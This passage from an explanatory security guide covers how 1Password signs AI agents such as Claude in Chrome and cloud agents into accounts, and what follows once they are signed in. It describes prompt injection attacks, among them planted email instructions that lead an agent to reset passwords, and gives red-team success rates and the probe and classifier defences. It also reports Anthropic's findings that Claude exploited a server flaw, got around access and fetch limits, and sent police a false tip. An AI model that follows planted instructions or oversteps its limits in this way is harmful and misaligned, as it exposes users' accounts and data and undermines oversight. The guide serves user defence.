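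The basic weakness seems to remain. The extension's release notes from the end of June to 1 December 2026 mention no technical fix. Agentic Mode helps only while an agent is working, because the menus are still there when people browse for themselves.

### Settings to check

Most of these settings are in the 1Password extension. To reach them, select the 1Password icon in the browser's toolbar, open the account menu in the top left corner and choose Settings.

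- Shorten the time before 1Password locks, under "Security & privacy". Eight hours is long for someone who uses agents, and unlocking again with a fingerprint takes a second. An agent can't use a locked extension at all.
- Turn on "Ask before filling" for logins and personal details. Zenity found that Comet's agent couldn't see this prompt, so it protects against agents that 1Password doesn't recognise as well as against clickjacking. 1Password doesn't explain whether it adds a second prompt to the logins a user approves for Claude.
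- Look for "Automatically sign in to 1Password in the browser". The option disappeared when 1Password disabled the feature. If it comes back, leave it off in any browser where an agent works.
- Set up two-factor authentication for the 1Password account itself. It won't protect an open vault, but it makes a stolen account password and Secret Key much less useful.

Locking the extension may not cancel a login that the user has already approved for Claude. 1Password doesn't list locking among the events that remove an approved login, so anyone who wants to withdraw one should also quit Chrome.

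Company administrators can set when 1Password locks for all employees and decide whether employees may use automatic sign-in. They should check that these rules work on employees' computers. On 29 September, 1Password fixed a fault that sometimes stopped the extension from applying a company's locking policy after an update. On 17 November, it fixed another that could make the extension ignore existing policies. Extensions older than version 8.12.46 may still have the second fault.

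These settings can't help if an agent has already been inside the vault, and the agent's report may not mention it. Comet told the user only that it had dealt with the meeting. Two strong warning signs are a tab that opens 1Password.com during a task unrelated to passwords and an account password that stops working. In either case, the user should stop the agent and, from another device, change the passwords for the most important accounts on their websites, starting with email. If the user changes only the 1Password password, the thief can still use everything the agent read.

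## Limiting what Claude does once it is signed in

1Password makes no guarantees about what Claude does after the website accepts the login, and leaves that to Anthropic's safeguards. Filling in the login details takes seconds, but Claude may then work in the account for an hour, so most of the period when something can go wrong comes after 1Password has finished.

### Why the account stays open after the task

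A website needs some way to recognise a signed-in browser from one click to the next, and it normally uses a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser stores for that site:

1. 1Password submits the username and password.
2. The website's server checks them, opens a record of the session and gives it a long random identifier.
3. The server sends the identifier to Chrome in a cookie.
4. Chrome attaches the cookie to every later request to that site. The server looks up the identifier and treats the request as the user's.

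The fourth step doesn't use the password, so the session continues after 1Password has discarded the login. The website sets how long the session lasts. A bank may end it after a few idle minutes, while a shop may keep someone signed in for weeks.

A second task can therefore use an account that the first task left signed in, without a request from 1Password. With a shop such as Amazon, this could happen a week later.

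Closing the tab doesn't sign Claude out, because the cookie belongs to the whole browser profile. Quitting Chrome is also unreliable, because some cookies remain after it quits and Chrome can restore the others if the user has set it to reopen the previous tabs.

Signing out through the website's own menu is better than deleting the cookie in Chrome, which removes only Chrome's copy. When a user signs out of a well-built site, the server stops accepting the identifier in the cookie, so any stolen copy becomes useless too.

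Many sites also mark the cookie "HttpOnly", which stops scripts on the page from reading it. That makes the cookie harder to steal, but it doesn't restrict Claude, because Chrome attaches the cookie automatically whenever Claude clicks something.

### What Claude can see in a signed-in account

Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that anything visible in those tabs becomes part of the conversation. Anthropic also runs one of its automatic checks on the latest screenshot and can keep a copy in its record of the check. 1Password keeps the password out of these screenshots but has no control over other secrets a website displays.

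Planted instructions are most dangerous when Claude has access to an open inbox. Many websites send one-time codes by email, and most let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. While Claude is sorting a user's mail, it could read a message containing a planted instruction to reset the user's password at an online shop. Claude could request the reset, return to the inbox, open the link and enter a password chosen by the attacker. The attacker would then have a working login, and 1Password would never have received a request.

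Claude in Chrome is supposed to ask before it enters sensitive information, so the user might get a chance to stop this. But the risk is still a good reason to treat an email account as more sensitive than the accounts at shops that send mail to it.

Some business dashboards show an existing API key whenever an administrator asks, and others show a key only once, when someone creates it. An agent in an administrator's session could reach either kind. A copied key keeps working after the user signs out, until someone deletes it on the website. The same is true of backup codes, which many sites provide in case a person loses their phone.

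A leak of personal data is harder to recover from. An order page can show a home address and phone number, and a health portal can show a diagnosis, and no one can cancel and reissue these. Claude could leak them just by putting them into a web address, as Comet did with a stolen password.

Opening Claude's side panel also triggers a screenshot of the active tab. Anyone looking at a bank statement should switch to another tab before opening the panel, even if the task has nothing to do with the bank.

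### How often prompt injection succeeds

Anthropic published new browser tests in August 2026, when it released Claude in Chrome to all paying customers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in its original test, from the 2025 pilot, succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic therefore retired that test.

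Its replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Anthropic gives the rates for attacks that reached the model, since Claude sometimes never opens the page with the planted text. The extra safeguards are probes, which scan what Claude reads, and a classifier, which checks what Claude is about to do.

| Model | Success rate without extra safeguards | Success rate with extra safeguards |
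|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, using the probes available in November 2025 |
| Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | Not stated | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Not stated | 0.3% |

Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. It doesn't state how many attacks it ran, though a rate of 0.3% implies at least a few hundred. It also doesn't state how many tries each attacker had, and an attacker who can keep revising a message might succeed more often than 0.3% of the time.

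Anthropic also publishes prompt injection results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported from the July card that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The card's summary lists prompt injection among the areas where Anthropic saw the largest gains over the previous model, Opus 4.8. In May, Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in 129 browser environments, and VentureBeat reported an attack success rate of about 31% before safeguards. The matching count of 129 suggests the same set of tests, but the two results are comparable only if Opus 5 also ran without safeguards.

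A test by the security firm Gray Swan covers prompt injection both inside and outside the browser. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. This may be the more useful comparison because it accounts for attackers who try more than once.

The August rates are recent but don't describe the newest Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic tested as agents. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and that model's card has a separate section on prompt injection, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

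### Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers have also demonstrated attacks on the extension, but they don't measure how often the attacks succeed. Zenity Labs, which also attacked Comet, hid instructions in an email and got Claude in Chrome to run code in the browser. Its researchers began with a harmless pop-up message, a traditional way to prove that an attack works, then took over accounts on several platforms. They had warned about the extension's ability to run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, because it lets a misled agent do more than click and type.

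Another attack bypassed the model's judgement about which text to trust. The security company Koi published it on 26 March 2026 as ShadowPrompt. According to Penligent, a flaw in the Claude extension let any website send Claude a prompt that arrived in the side panel as if the user had typed it. The user only had to visit the site. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* advised users to check for version 1.0.41 or later, which they can do on Chrome's extensions page.

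The success rate of attacks that use planted text doesn't measure this kind of flaw. Claude might resist every hostile web page in a test and still obey a message that seems to come from its own user.

### Why one percentage can mislead

The 2025 results are dated, but they show how much the measured success rate of attacks depends on the test. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic's safeguards had cut this rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. By November, Anthropic had reached a rate of 1.4% with Opus 4.5 and improved safeguards, against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment and combined techniques already known to work.

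Against the stronger attacks of August 2026, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time, about twelve times its earlier rate. The attacks may not explain the whole increase, because Anthropic had also changed the model's thinking settings and the method for grading results. But the model itself had not become worse, and the low 2026 rates could rise in the same way when attackers find new techniques.

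The number of attempts matters as much. VentureBeat reported results from February 2026 for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, a broader setting than the browser. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic's safety guide for Claude in Chrome gives a much lower figure, less than 0.08%, from internal tests that combine known attack techniques. In late November the guide still attributed that figure to Opus 4.8, so the figure is a poor measure of the risk to current users.

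### How small risks add up

The following calculation is illustrative. Let *p* be the chance that one encounter with hostile text misleads Claude, and *n* the number of encounters. If they are independent, Claude resists all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one successful attack is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance that Claude resists every time is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63%. Anthropic's 2026 figures give these results in the same formula:

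| Success rate per encounter | 10 encounters | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% (upper figure in the safety guide) | 0.8% | 7.7% | 55% |
| 0.3% (Fable 5 with safeguards) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% (illustrative) | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.8% (Opus 5 without extra safeguards) | 32% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The formula gives zero for any number of encounters if the rate is zero, but a test can't establish that the rate is exactly zero. If attackers fail in all of 129 independent scenarios, the true rate could still, at the 95% confidence level, be as high as about 2.3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 encounters would be about 90%. The result for Opus 5 is very good, but 129 scenarios are too few to distinguish a tiny risk from one that matters to a heavy user.

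Real exposure differs from the table mainly because *n* is the number of hostile encounters, and most web pages contain no attack. Someone who asks Claude to check an order once a week may go years without Claude encountering an attack. A business that has Claude read every message from strangers could face many, especially if an attacker knows Claude is reading them.

Encounters aren't independent either. If Claude recognises a trick once, it will probably recognise a copy of it the next day. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one very strong attack got through 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. From the single-attempt rate, the formula would predict 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Repetition still helped the attacker a great deal, but by the hundredth attempt it helped much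 less than the formula predicts.

The same dependence can also work against users, because a trick that gets past one person's Claude may get past everyone's until Anthropic responds. If a message reached 100,000 people's agents and succeeded 0.3% of the time, about 300 people would be victims. An attack can therefore be worthwhile for the attacker even when the risk to each user is low.

The harm from a successful attack depends on the account. Misleading Claude in a newspaper account might achieve nothing, but a single success in an administrator's Stripe account could be very expensive. Users have little influence over *p*, but they can choose which accounts Claude enters and how much text from strangers it reads there.

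### Mistakes without an attacker

Claude can also do the wrong thing when nobody is trying to mislead it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites and systems:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.
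- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

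IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported one such mistake, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

The tasks were ordinary. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), lists web searches, scientific analysis, filling in forms and collecting data. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task the way it was supposed to, it looked for a way around the obstacle instead of stopping.

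People usually want agents to be persistent, which makes it hard to stop an agent from working around obstacles. Claude has more ways to do this once it is signed in to an account. If a shop refused to cancel an order, a persistent agent might change the delivery address, open a dispute or write to the seller in the user's name, all without needing the password again.

These cases came from evaluations and Anthropic's internal use, so they don't show how often Claude in Chrome makes similar mistakes for customers. Anthropic still responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

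Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about the target and the permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures. For the same reason, "Check whether my order has shipped. Don't change anything, and stop if you can't find it" is a safer request than "Sort out my Amazon order". A specific request won't stop a determined attacker, but it gives Claude fewer reasons to improvise and makes it easier for the classifier to compare each action with what the user asked for.

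### Claude in Chrome's own safeguards

Anthropic's defences begin with training. It collects successful attacks from automated tools, outside testers and real use, and trains later models to recognise them. When Claude is working, further checks operate around the model:

1. Claude opens a page or an email, and a probe scans the content for planted instructions.
2. If the probe finds a likely attack, it triggers a warning to Claude to treat the text with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user.
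3. Claude decides on its next action, such as opening another site or typing into a form.
4. The classifier compares that action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match.
5. Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the classifier keeps blocking it, Claude goes back to asking permission for each step.

The August tests support this combination. The attack success rate for Opus 5 fell from 3.8% without the extra safeguards to zero with them. The probes available in November 2025 had reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%, so scanning the text is probably not enough without also checking the action. But Anthropic improved the model, the probes and the classifier together, and its figures don't show how much each contributed.

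Harmful actions are much harder for the classifier to detect when they resemble the task, such as sending a refund to the wrong customer when the user has asked Claude to process refunds. It can more easily detect an unrelated action, such as forwarding the user's mail when the task is to check an order. Claude in Chrome uses the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code, so the attacks that Apollo Research got past auto mode might also work against Claude in Chrome.

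**Approval modes.** Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, which the user chooses from a menu in the chat box:

- *Manually approve* makes Claude ask before it acts. In the older version of the side panel, the user approves a plan at the start, and Claude asks again if it needs to depart from the plan.
- *Automatically approve* relies on the classifier and is the default in the Cowork side panel.
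- *Skip all approvals* removes both the questions and the automatic check on actions.

The best test results apply to automatic approval, because those tests included the classifier. They don't apply when a user skips approvals, and there is little reason to do that in a signed-in account. Manual approval should be safer for a short task with a few important steps, but people who approve by habit may get less protection than they expect. Anthropic recommends either watching closely or switching to manual approval when a task involves money, important files or messages in the user's name.

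On some websites, the user must approve each action Claude takes, unless they choose "Always allow actions on this site". Even with that setting, Claude is supposed to ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation, such as letting another app use the account. Approving one action at a time is better for important accounts, because permanent approval also covers parts of the site that the user wasn't thinking about.

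Claude can't open adult sites or known sites for pirated content, though Anthropic admits that its lists of these sites probably have gaps. Anthropic also blocked financial sites during the 2025 pilot, but Claude now asks the user for permission to open them. A user who clicks Allow can give Claude access to a bank account, which Anthropic advises against.

Employers can set stricter limits. An allowlist confines Claude to named sites, and a blocklist excludes sites even if the employee has approved them. According to Anthropic, the same lists cover Cowork's built-in browser. If an employee types a blocked address there, the page opens, but Claude's tools don't work on it. These limits are more dependable because they don't rely on Claude or a classifier recognising an attack.

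The permissions guide bars Claude from making purchases, creating accounts, trading investments and permanently deleting messages or files, whatever mode the user has chosen. It also bars Claude from following instructions it finds in emails or web content. Prompt injection attacks rely on Claude following such instructions, and the test results show that it sometimes does.

It isn't clear how firm the other prohibitions are. The ban on purchases fits poorly with the launch post's Audible example, in which Claude spends a credit on an audiobook. In November, Anthropic's safety guide left purchases out of its shorter list of prohibited actions and told users they were responsible for any purchases Claude made. The permissions guide allows Claude to enter sensitive information with the user's approval, but the safety guide both prohibits this and mentions a confirmation for it.

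Anthropic doesn't explain whether separate software enforces these rules or Claude only learned to follow them in training. If Claude relies on training alone, a planted instruction might cause it to break one. Until Anthropic clarifies this, users have reason to watch the checkout page as carefully as they would without the ban.

### How to use an account and close it afterwards

The most useful precautions come before the task starts, because they still work if Claude makes a mistake and the user doesn't notice.

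1. **Choose a low-risk account.** A library or a shop with no saved payment card is a good place to begin. Banking, health, government and main email accounts are poor choices.
2. **Use a limited role if the site offers one.** A view-only login, like the one suggested earlier for Stripe, limits the damage even if Claude makes a mistake.
3. **Close other tabs, or use a separate browser profile.** Closing a tab keeps its contents out of the screenshots, but Claude may be able to reopen the site with the cookie that remains. A separate Chrome profile has its own cookies, so Claude can't use accounts that are open in the main one. The separate profile needs both the Claude and 1Password extensions for 1Password to fill a login there.
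4. **Write a narrow request.** It should say which site to use, what Claude may change and when to stop. For anything involving money or messages to other people, manual approval is worth the extra clicks.
5. **Watch for purchases and changes to settings.** New delivery addresses, recovery emails, mail-forwarding rules, API keys and connected apps deserve particular attention, because they can outlast the session. If Claude opens an unexpected site or asks for unrelated information, the user should stop the task immediately.
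6. **Sign out on the website.** The user should do this through the site's own menu as soon as the task ends, then reload the page to check that it asks for a login.
7. **Revoke other sessions if anything looked wrong.** Many sites list signed-in devices under their security settings and offer a button to sign out of all of them. Claude works in the user's own Chrome, so its session may look the same as the user's. Ending every session is safer than guessing which one to remove.
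8. **Remove the site's permission.** In the Claude side panel, the user opens the menu with three dots, chooses "Extension settings", and removes the site from "Your approved sites".
9. **Disconnect 1Password if it is no longer needed.** The Disconnect button on the Connectors page stops Claude from requesting more logins but doesn't sign the user out of any website, so it can't replace the sixth step.

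After a suspected attack, the user should also change the account's password, because some sites let a signed-in person view or replace security details without entering the old password. Changing the password ends other sessions on only some websites, so the user should then sign out of all devices. The user should separately replace any API keys or backup codes that Claude could have seen. The user should then check recent orders, sent messages and the settings in the fifth step, since a forwarding rule added by an attacker will keep copying mail after every session has ended.

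## Signing in through agents that run in the cloud

When Claude signs in through Chrome on a Mac, the password only has to move between programs on one computer. A cloud agent works in a browser on a company's servers, so the password has to leave the user's computer to reach the login page. The user approves the request on their own device, and 1Password fills in the form in the cloud browser.

A cloud agent can keep working after the user closes the laptop, but the user has to trust whoever runs the machine where the password becomes readable.

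*Delegated authority, running locally* (Culea, 2026) sorts agents by where they run and whose authority they use. An agent has *delegated* authority if it acts for a particular person, *bounded* authority if it works within a fixed set of permissions, and *autonomous* authority if it makes unsupervised decisions across tasks. Claude on a Mac runs locally with delegated authority. Cloud agents that use 1Password also act for a particular person, but companies advertise some of them as working on their own initiative, which brings them closer to autonomous agents.

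### Secure Agentic Autofill with Browserbase

1Password's first product for a remote browser was Secure Agentic Autofill, which opened for early access on 8 October 2025. It works with Director, an agent from Browserbase for people who don't write code. The user describes a job in ordinary language, such as gathering invoices, and Director does it in a headless browser, which runs without displaying a window.

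The developer guide from 1Password describes the sign-in:

1. **Pairing.** On Director's website, the user selects "Connect 1Password" and chooses a 1Password account. 1Password checks that the other party is director.ai and rejects anyone else.
2. **The encrypted channel.** The 1Password app on the user's computer sets up an encrypted connection to the remote browser.
3. **The request.** The user tells Director to sign in to a particular website using 1Password. When Director reaches the login page, it sends a request over the channel for a login that matches the site.
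4. **Approval.** The 1Password app shows a prompt on the user's computer. The user can pick a different login for the same site, then approve with a fingerprint or refuse.
5. **The fill.** The app encrypts the login and sends it to a copy of the 1Password extension in the remote browser. The extension puts only the details the form needs into the page.
6. **New keys.** The two sides exchange new key material before the next fill.

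Unlike 1Password for Claude, this also works on Windows and Linux. Every fill brings up its own approval prompt, whereas with Claude, an approved login can stay available to the agent session for up to nine hours.

The user has to stay near an unlocked computer, which removes some of the benefit of a cloud agent. If the 1Password app is locked, Director shows a warning that the request is taking longer than expected, and the user has to unlock the app and try again. Director can pair with 1Password on only one device at a time, so connecting a laptop disconnects the desktop at the office. If the connection disappears and the user hasn't set up another device, they may want to check whether someone else has access to the 1Password account.

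Pairing reveals a little information even when the user refuses every request. 1Password warns that Browserbase may be able to tell whether a matching login exists. That hardly matters for a large shop, but having an account with a clinic or a dating site can be sensitive. 1Password doesn't explain the cause, but it could be timing, since a request with no match can fail at once while one with a match has to wait for a person. Prompts for sites unrelated to the task would suggest that something is testing which accounts the user has.

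1Password suggests trying the integration with a made-up login on autofill.me, a site with sample forms. This is a sensible way to see the prompt before using a real account.

### What the encryption protects

The channel uses the Noise framework, like the relay on the Mac, but it crosses the internet, where an attacker may be able to record the traffic. Changing the keys limits how much of that recording a stolen key can decrypt. For example, the two sides might use key *K₁* for a fill on Monday and *K₂* for one on Tuesday, and delete each key after use. If no one can compute *K₁* from *K₂*, an attacker who recorded Monday's traffic and steals *K₂* on Tuesday still can't read Monday's password.

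Cryptographers usually call this forward secrecy. 1Password calls it "post-compromise security", which normally means protecting later messages, so that a thief who copied *K₂* loses access once the two sides agree on *K₃*. A new key exchange after every fill can provide both kinds of protection, as long as the attacker no longer controls either side.

Neither kind of protection helps while an attacker controls the remote machine. End-to-end encryption hides a message from the companies that carry it, but Browserbase runs the computer at one of the ends. Wang accurately describes that end as 1Password's own extension, but the extension runs in Browserbase's browser and has to decrypt the password there. A server's administrator can normally inspect the memory of the programs on it, and neither company describes special hardware or any other measure that would prevent this.

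1Password tells people to install its extension only on trusted computers, because the extension is designed for people who trust their browser and any other extensions in it. At home, a user can check which extensions Chrome has and keep it up to date, but a Director user can't inspect Browserbase's servers and has to rely on the company.

The damage from a break-in at Browserbase should still be limited. Browserbase can't list the items in the user's vault, change them, or open one without approval. An attacker there could steal the logins that 1Password filled during the break-in, and perhaps take over those accounts, but couldn't steal the whole vault. A user who had given Director a copy of every password would be much worse off.

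An agent can request any website login in a customer's vault, but it has to wait for a person to approve each request. Browserbase's announcement makes this access sound much broader than it is by promising agents "secure, instant access to any credential" in the vault.

### How 1Password for Agents works

1Password for Agents, announced on 22 October 2026, offers a similar service to assistants from several companies. One of 1Password's examples is an agent that orders groceries from Instacart for a dinner party. According to 1Password, the sign-in would go like this:

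1. The agent reaches Instacart's sign-in form and uses its own digital key to prove its identity to 1Password.
2. It requests the Instacart login and gives a reason.
3. The user sees the request on their own device and approves or refuses it. If several logins match, the user chooses one.
4. 1Password fills the password or one-time code into the form.
5. Once Instacart accepts the login, 1Password removes the credential, and the agent starts shopping.

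1Password doesn't explain what kind of key the agent has, but it is probably part of a key pair, as with a passkey. It also isn't clear whether each user's agent has a separate key or one key covers a company's whole service. A thief who stole a shared key could send requests to far more people than one who stole a single user's key.

The key can prove which agent sent a request but not whether the agent is doing what the user wants. An agent ordering groceries could be misled into requesting the user's email login. The request would still be valid, so the user would have to notice that a grocery order doesn't need that login.

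Checking a sign-in request before approving it may be harder with a cloud agent. Someone using Claude on a Mac can compare the prompt with the browser tab. If a cloud agent makes a request while its user is on a train, the user may have only a phone and the agent's short explanation to judge it by. When the reason for the request isn't obvious, it is better to refuse and check the task later.

1Password warns that how often the user has to approve sign-ins may vary by integration. An agent that checks an account every morning needs either daily approval or some form of lasting permission, and the companies have an incentive to reduce interruptions. Browserbase wrote in 2025 that it wanted people to oversee large transactions without "constant approval prompts". That is a reasonable aim, but a lasting permission would let a misled agent sign in when nobody was watching. Before connecting an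 agent, users should find out whether one approval covers a single sign-in or many.

**Accounts and keys that the agent creates.** 1Password says it saves new account information in the user's vault, and it suggests that people building an app could save their API keys there too. It doesn't explain who chooses the password for a new account. If the agent makes one up, the password is in the agent's context before 1Password saves it. The same is true of an API key that a website displays while the agent is reading the page. Saving a password or key to the vault doesn't remove it from the agent's context, so the user should replace any important ones without the agent's help.

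### Which agents worked at launch

On the day of the announcement, 1Password's product page listed only Muse and Grok Bot as available, and even those were "rolling out over the coming days". The announcement names five main partners and describes most of their integrations in the present tense, as if they were ready. The product page is the better guide because customers go there to connect an agent.

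| Agent | Company | Status on 22 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Meta | Rolling out |
| Grok Bot | SpaceXSI | Rolling out |
| Claude Duet | Anthropic | Announced; Anthropic said "soon" |
| ChatGPT Work and dots | OpenAI | Announced; no date given |
| Townie | Town | Announced; no date given |
| Director | Browserbase | In early access since October 2025, through the older integration |

1Password also named Browser Use, Dana, Instinct, KERNEL, Perplexity, Ramp, Tomo and Wajo as partners working on integrations. Browserbase is also on that list, which suggests its older integration was not yet part of the new platform. 1Password runs a waitlist for people whose agent isn't ready and tells customers to check its product page for the current list.

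OpenAI's statement about its 1Password integration is better read as a description of what the integration will do than as a description of a finished product. Glen Coates, OpenAI's head of app platform, said that "our integration with 1Password gives agents a secure way to access accounts", but the product page did not offer a connection for ChatGPT Work or dots.

Claude Duet was less widely available than the announcement implies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), published a day earlier, describes it as a new app in which Claude works as a "proactive agent". Anthropic opened a research preview by waitlist to Pro and Max subscribers in the United States. In October, anyone who wanted Duet to use 1Password therefore had to get into the preview and then wait for the integration. Ami Vora of Anthropic said Duet already asks before signing in anywhere, and that 1Password would later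 complete the sign-in with passwords people already have. Connecting 1Password to Claude Desktop on a Mac doesn't give Duet the same access.

The new integrations are for Individual and Families accounts, which doesn't suit Town well because its assistant is meant for employees and their colleagues. The integrations come at no extra cost, as Levytam (2026) reported in *1Password Lets AI Agents Sign In Without Seeing Your Passwords*. A company that wants a cloud agent sooner can use the Browserbase integration with a 1Password Business account if an administrator turns on the same policy that the Claude integration needs.

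### How the cloud and Mac designs compare

1Password doesn't say where each partner's browser runs, and some agents may use more than one. The last column of this table describes an agent whose browser runs in the cloud.

| | 1Password for Claude on a Mac | Browserbase Director | 1Password for Agents, with a cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where 1Password decrypts the password to fill it | In the user's own Chrome | In the remote browser | Probably in the remote browser; 1Password gives no details |
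| Who runs that machine | The user | Browserbase | The agent's company or a supplier |
| How 1Password identifies the agent | Apple code signature, then keys for each agent session | A check at pairing that the partner is director.ai | The agent's digital key |
| Where the user approves | In the 1Password app on the same Mac | In the 1Password app on the user's computer | On the user's own device |
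| What the user must trust | 1Password, Anthropic's software and the Mac | 1Password, the user's computer, and Browserbase's servers and staff | 1Password, the user's device, and the company that runs the browser |
| How long 1Password keeps the approved login available | Until the agent session ends, or nine hours at most | One fill for each approval | Until the website accepts the login; later sign-ins may or may not need approval |

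In all three designs, the website decides how long the account stays open after the fill.

The user's control over requests is the protection that changes least when the agent runs in the cloud, because it depends on 1Password's software and the user's own device. A cloud company can't approve a login for the user unless the user has given it lasting permission. The rest of the vault also stays encrypted, and the agent can't access it.

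The cloud design gives an attacker less to steal than the Mac design does. A new remote browser isn't signed in to the accounts the user has left open in Chrome, and it has no unlocked tab at 1Password.com. The theft that Zenity Labs demonstrated in Comet depended on an extension that could open the user's whole vault. In Director, the extension receives only the item the user approved, so an attacker who planted an instruction could steal much less. That advantage shrinks if the cloud company reuses the browser profile for later tasks and the profile stays signed in to more accounts.

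Keeping the password out of the model's context depends much more on the cloud company. On the Mac, Claude stops reading the page during the fill, and 1Password clears the fields if the submission fails. 1Password's guide to the Browserbase integration doesn't describe either step. If the agent's software copied the page while it contained the password, the password could end up in the model's context or in a recording of the session. 1Password says agents on the new platform can't read the credential, but it doesn't explain what prevents them.

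Website matching may also be weaker. 1Password says Director can request logins that match the website the user named, and 1Password's extension presumably checks the page before filling, as it does in Chrome. But the extension gets the page's address from the browser, so an attacker who controlled the server could alter the browser to report the real site's address for a fake page.

1Password and Anthropic both promise that passwords never enter Anthropic's systems when people use the Mac version. If Anthropic runs Duet's browser on its own servers, a password that 1Password fills there will enter Anthropic's systems, even if the model never reads it. Coates made a narrower promise for OpenAI, that the integration doesn't expose credentials "to the model", which is the most a company can promise when it runs the browser itself.

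### What 1Password has published, and what critics can check

1Password's security article for the Mac version covers the keys, the fill and the risks the company accepts. Its announcement and FAQ for 1Password for Agents describe the order of events but don't specify the encryption, the location of the browser, or what happens when a fill fails. They also don't list accepted risks, such as a dishonest employee at the agent's company. The Browserbase guide covers some of these details for Director, but Muse and Grok Bot may work differently.

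This leaves critics with little to examine. McNeal's report quotes 1Password's explanation but doesn't describe a test. Vargas cautioned that 1Password's guarantees for the Mac version end at sign-in, and the same is true of the new platform. 1Password acknowledges this limit in its FAQ and advises people to review the task and the account before approving.

The more serious objection, which is specific to the cloud, is that the company's server handles the password. This adds risk even for a user who already trusts Meta or OpenAI to run an agent with access to nearly everything in the account. A stolen password can still work after the task ends, and it may let a thief change security settings that the agent would never touch. It also exposes any other accounts where the user has reused it. Even a company the user trusts can be broken into. 1Password could answer much of this objection by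 publishing a security article for each integration and letting outside researchers test the remote fill.

Until then, cloud agents make sense only for accounts that have a unique password and where a break-in would do little harm, such as a grocery account without a saved card. The Mac version is better for more sensitive accounts because the password doesn't pass through another company's browser.

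### Signing a cloud agent out

A user can't end a remote session by quitting Chrome, because the cookie is on the company's server. Disconnecting 1Password doesn't end it either.

The most reliable way to sign the agent out is to end its session from the website's list of signed-in devices. The remote browser will often appear there as an unfamiliar computer in another city, which makes it easier to pick out than Claude's session on a Mac. If the site has no such list, the user can ask the agent to sign out, but can't be sure it has done so unless they can see the remote browser.

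A website may send an alert about a new sign-in soon after the user gives approval, which is normal when the browser is in a data centre. An alert when the user has approved nothing could mean that the agent has a lasting permission the user forgot about, or that someone has stolen the password. In either case, the user should sign out every device, change the password on the website and disconnect the agent until the cause is clear.

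## Tracing an agent's sign-in and how websites respond

If something goes wrong in an account that Claude has used, the evidence is in 1Password's history, the saved Claude session, Chrome's browsing history and the website's own logs, each of which covers a different part of the task. The saved session is usually the only one that shows which clicks were Claude's and which were the user's.

### What 1Password and Anthropic record

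1Password records every approved release of a login, called a grant, in the account's item usage history. The entry shows when someone approved the Amazon login, but not what happened on Amazon afterwards. 1Password doesn't say whether it records each fill separately, so if Claude signs in twice under one approval, the history might show only one event.

1Password's reports for businesses show who used an item in a shared vault, when, and on which device, but they don't cover employees' private vaults. 1Password's security article doesn't explain whether an administrator can tell a login released to Claude from one the employee filled in themselves. An administrator could find out by putting a dummy login in a shared vault, having an employee use it once by hand and once through Claude, and comparing the two report entries.

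Anthropic's record of the task, the saved Cowork session, is more detailed. On Enterprise plans, the side panel saves sessions this way only after an Owner enables Cowork in the cloud. Until then, employees have the older side panel, for which Anthropic doesn't mention a saved history.

A session appears in the employee's history, but Anthropic's guide for administrators doesn't describe a log where they could look up what Claude clicked. The guide explains how to restrict the sites Claude can use. It also says that zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic doesn't keep a customer's conversations, isn't available for Claude in Chrome. Anthropic may therefore hold records that the employer can't easily see.

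A company that monitors its network can also check for the extension's traffic, which goes to Claude's usual servers. Connections to those servers at the time of a purchase would suggest that Claude was active, but they wouldn't show what it was doing.

### What the website receives

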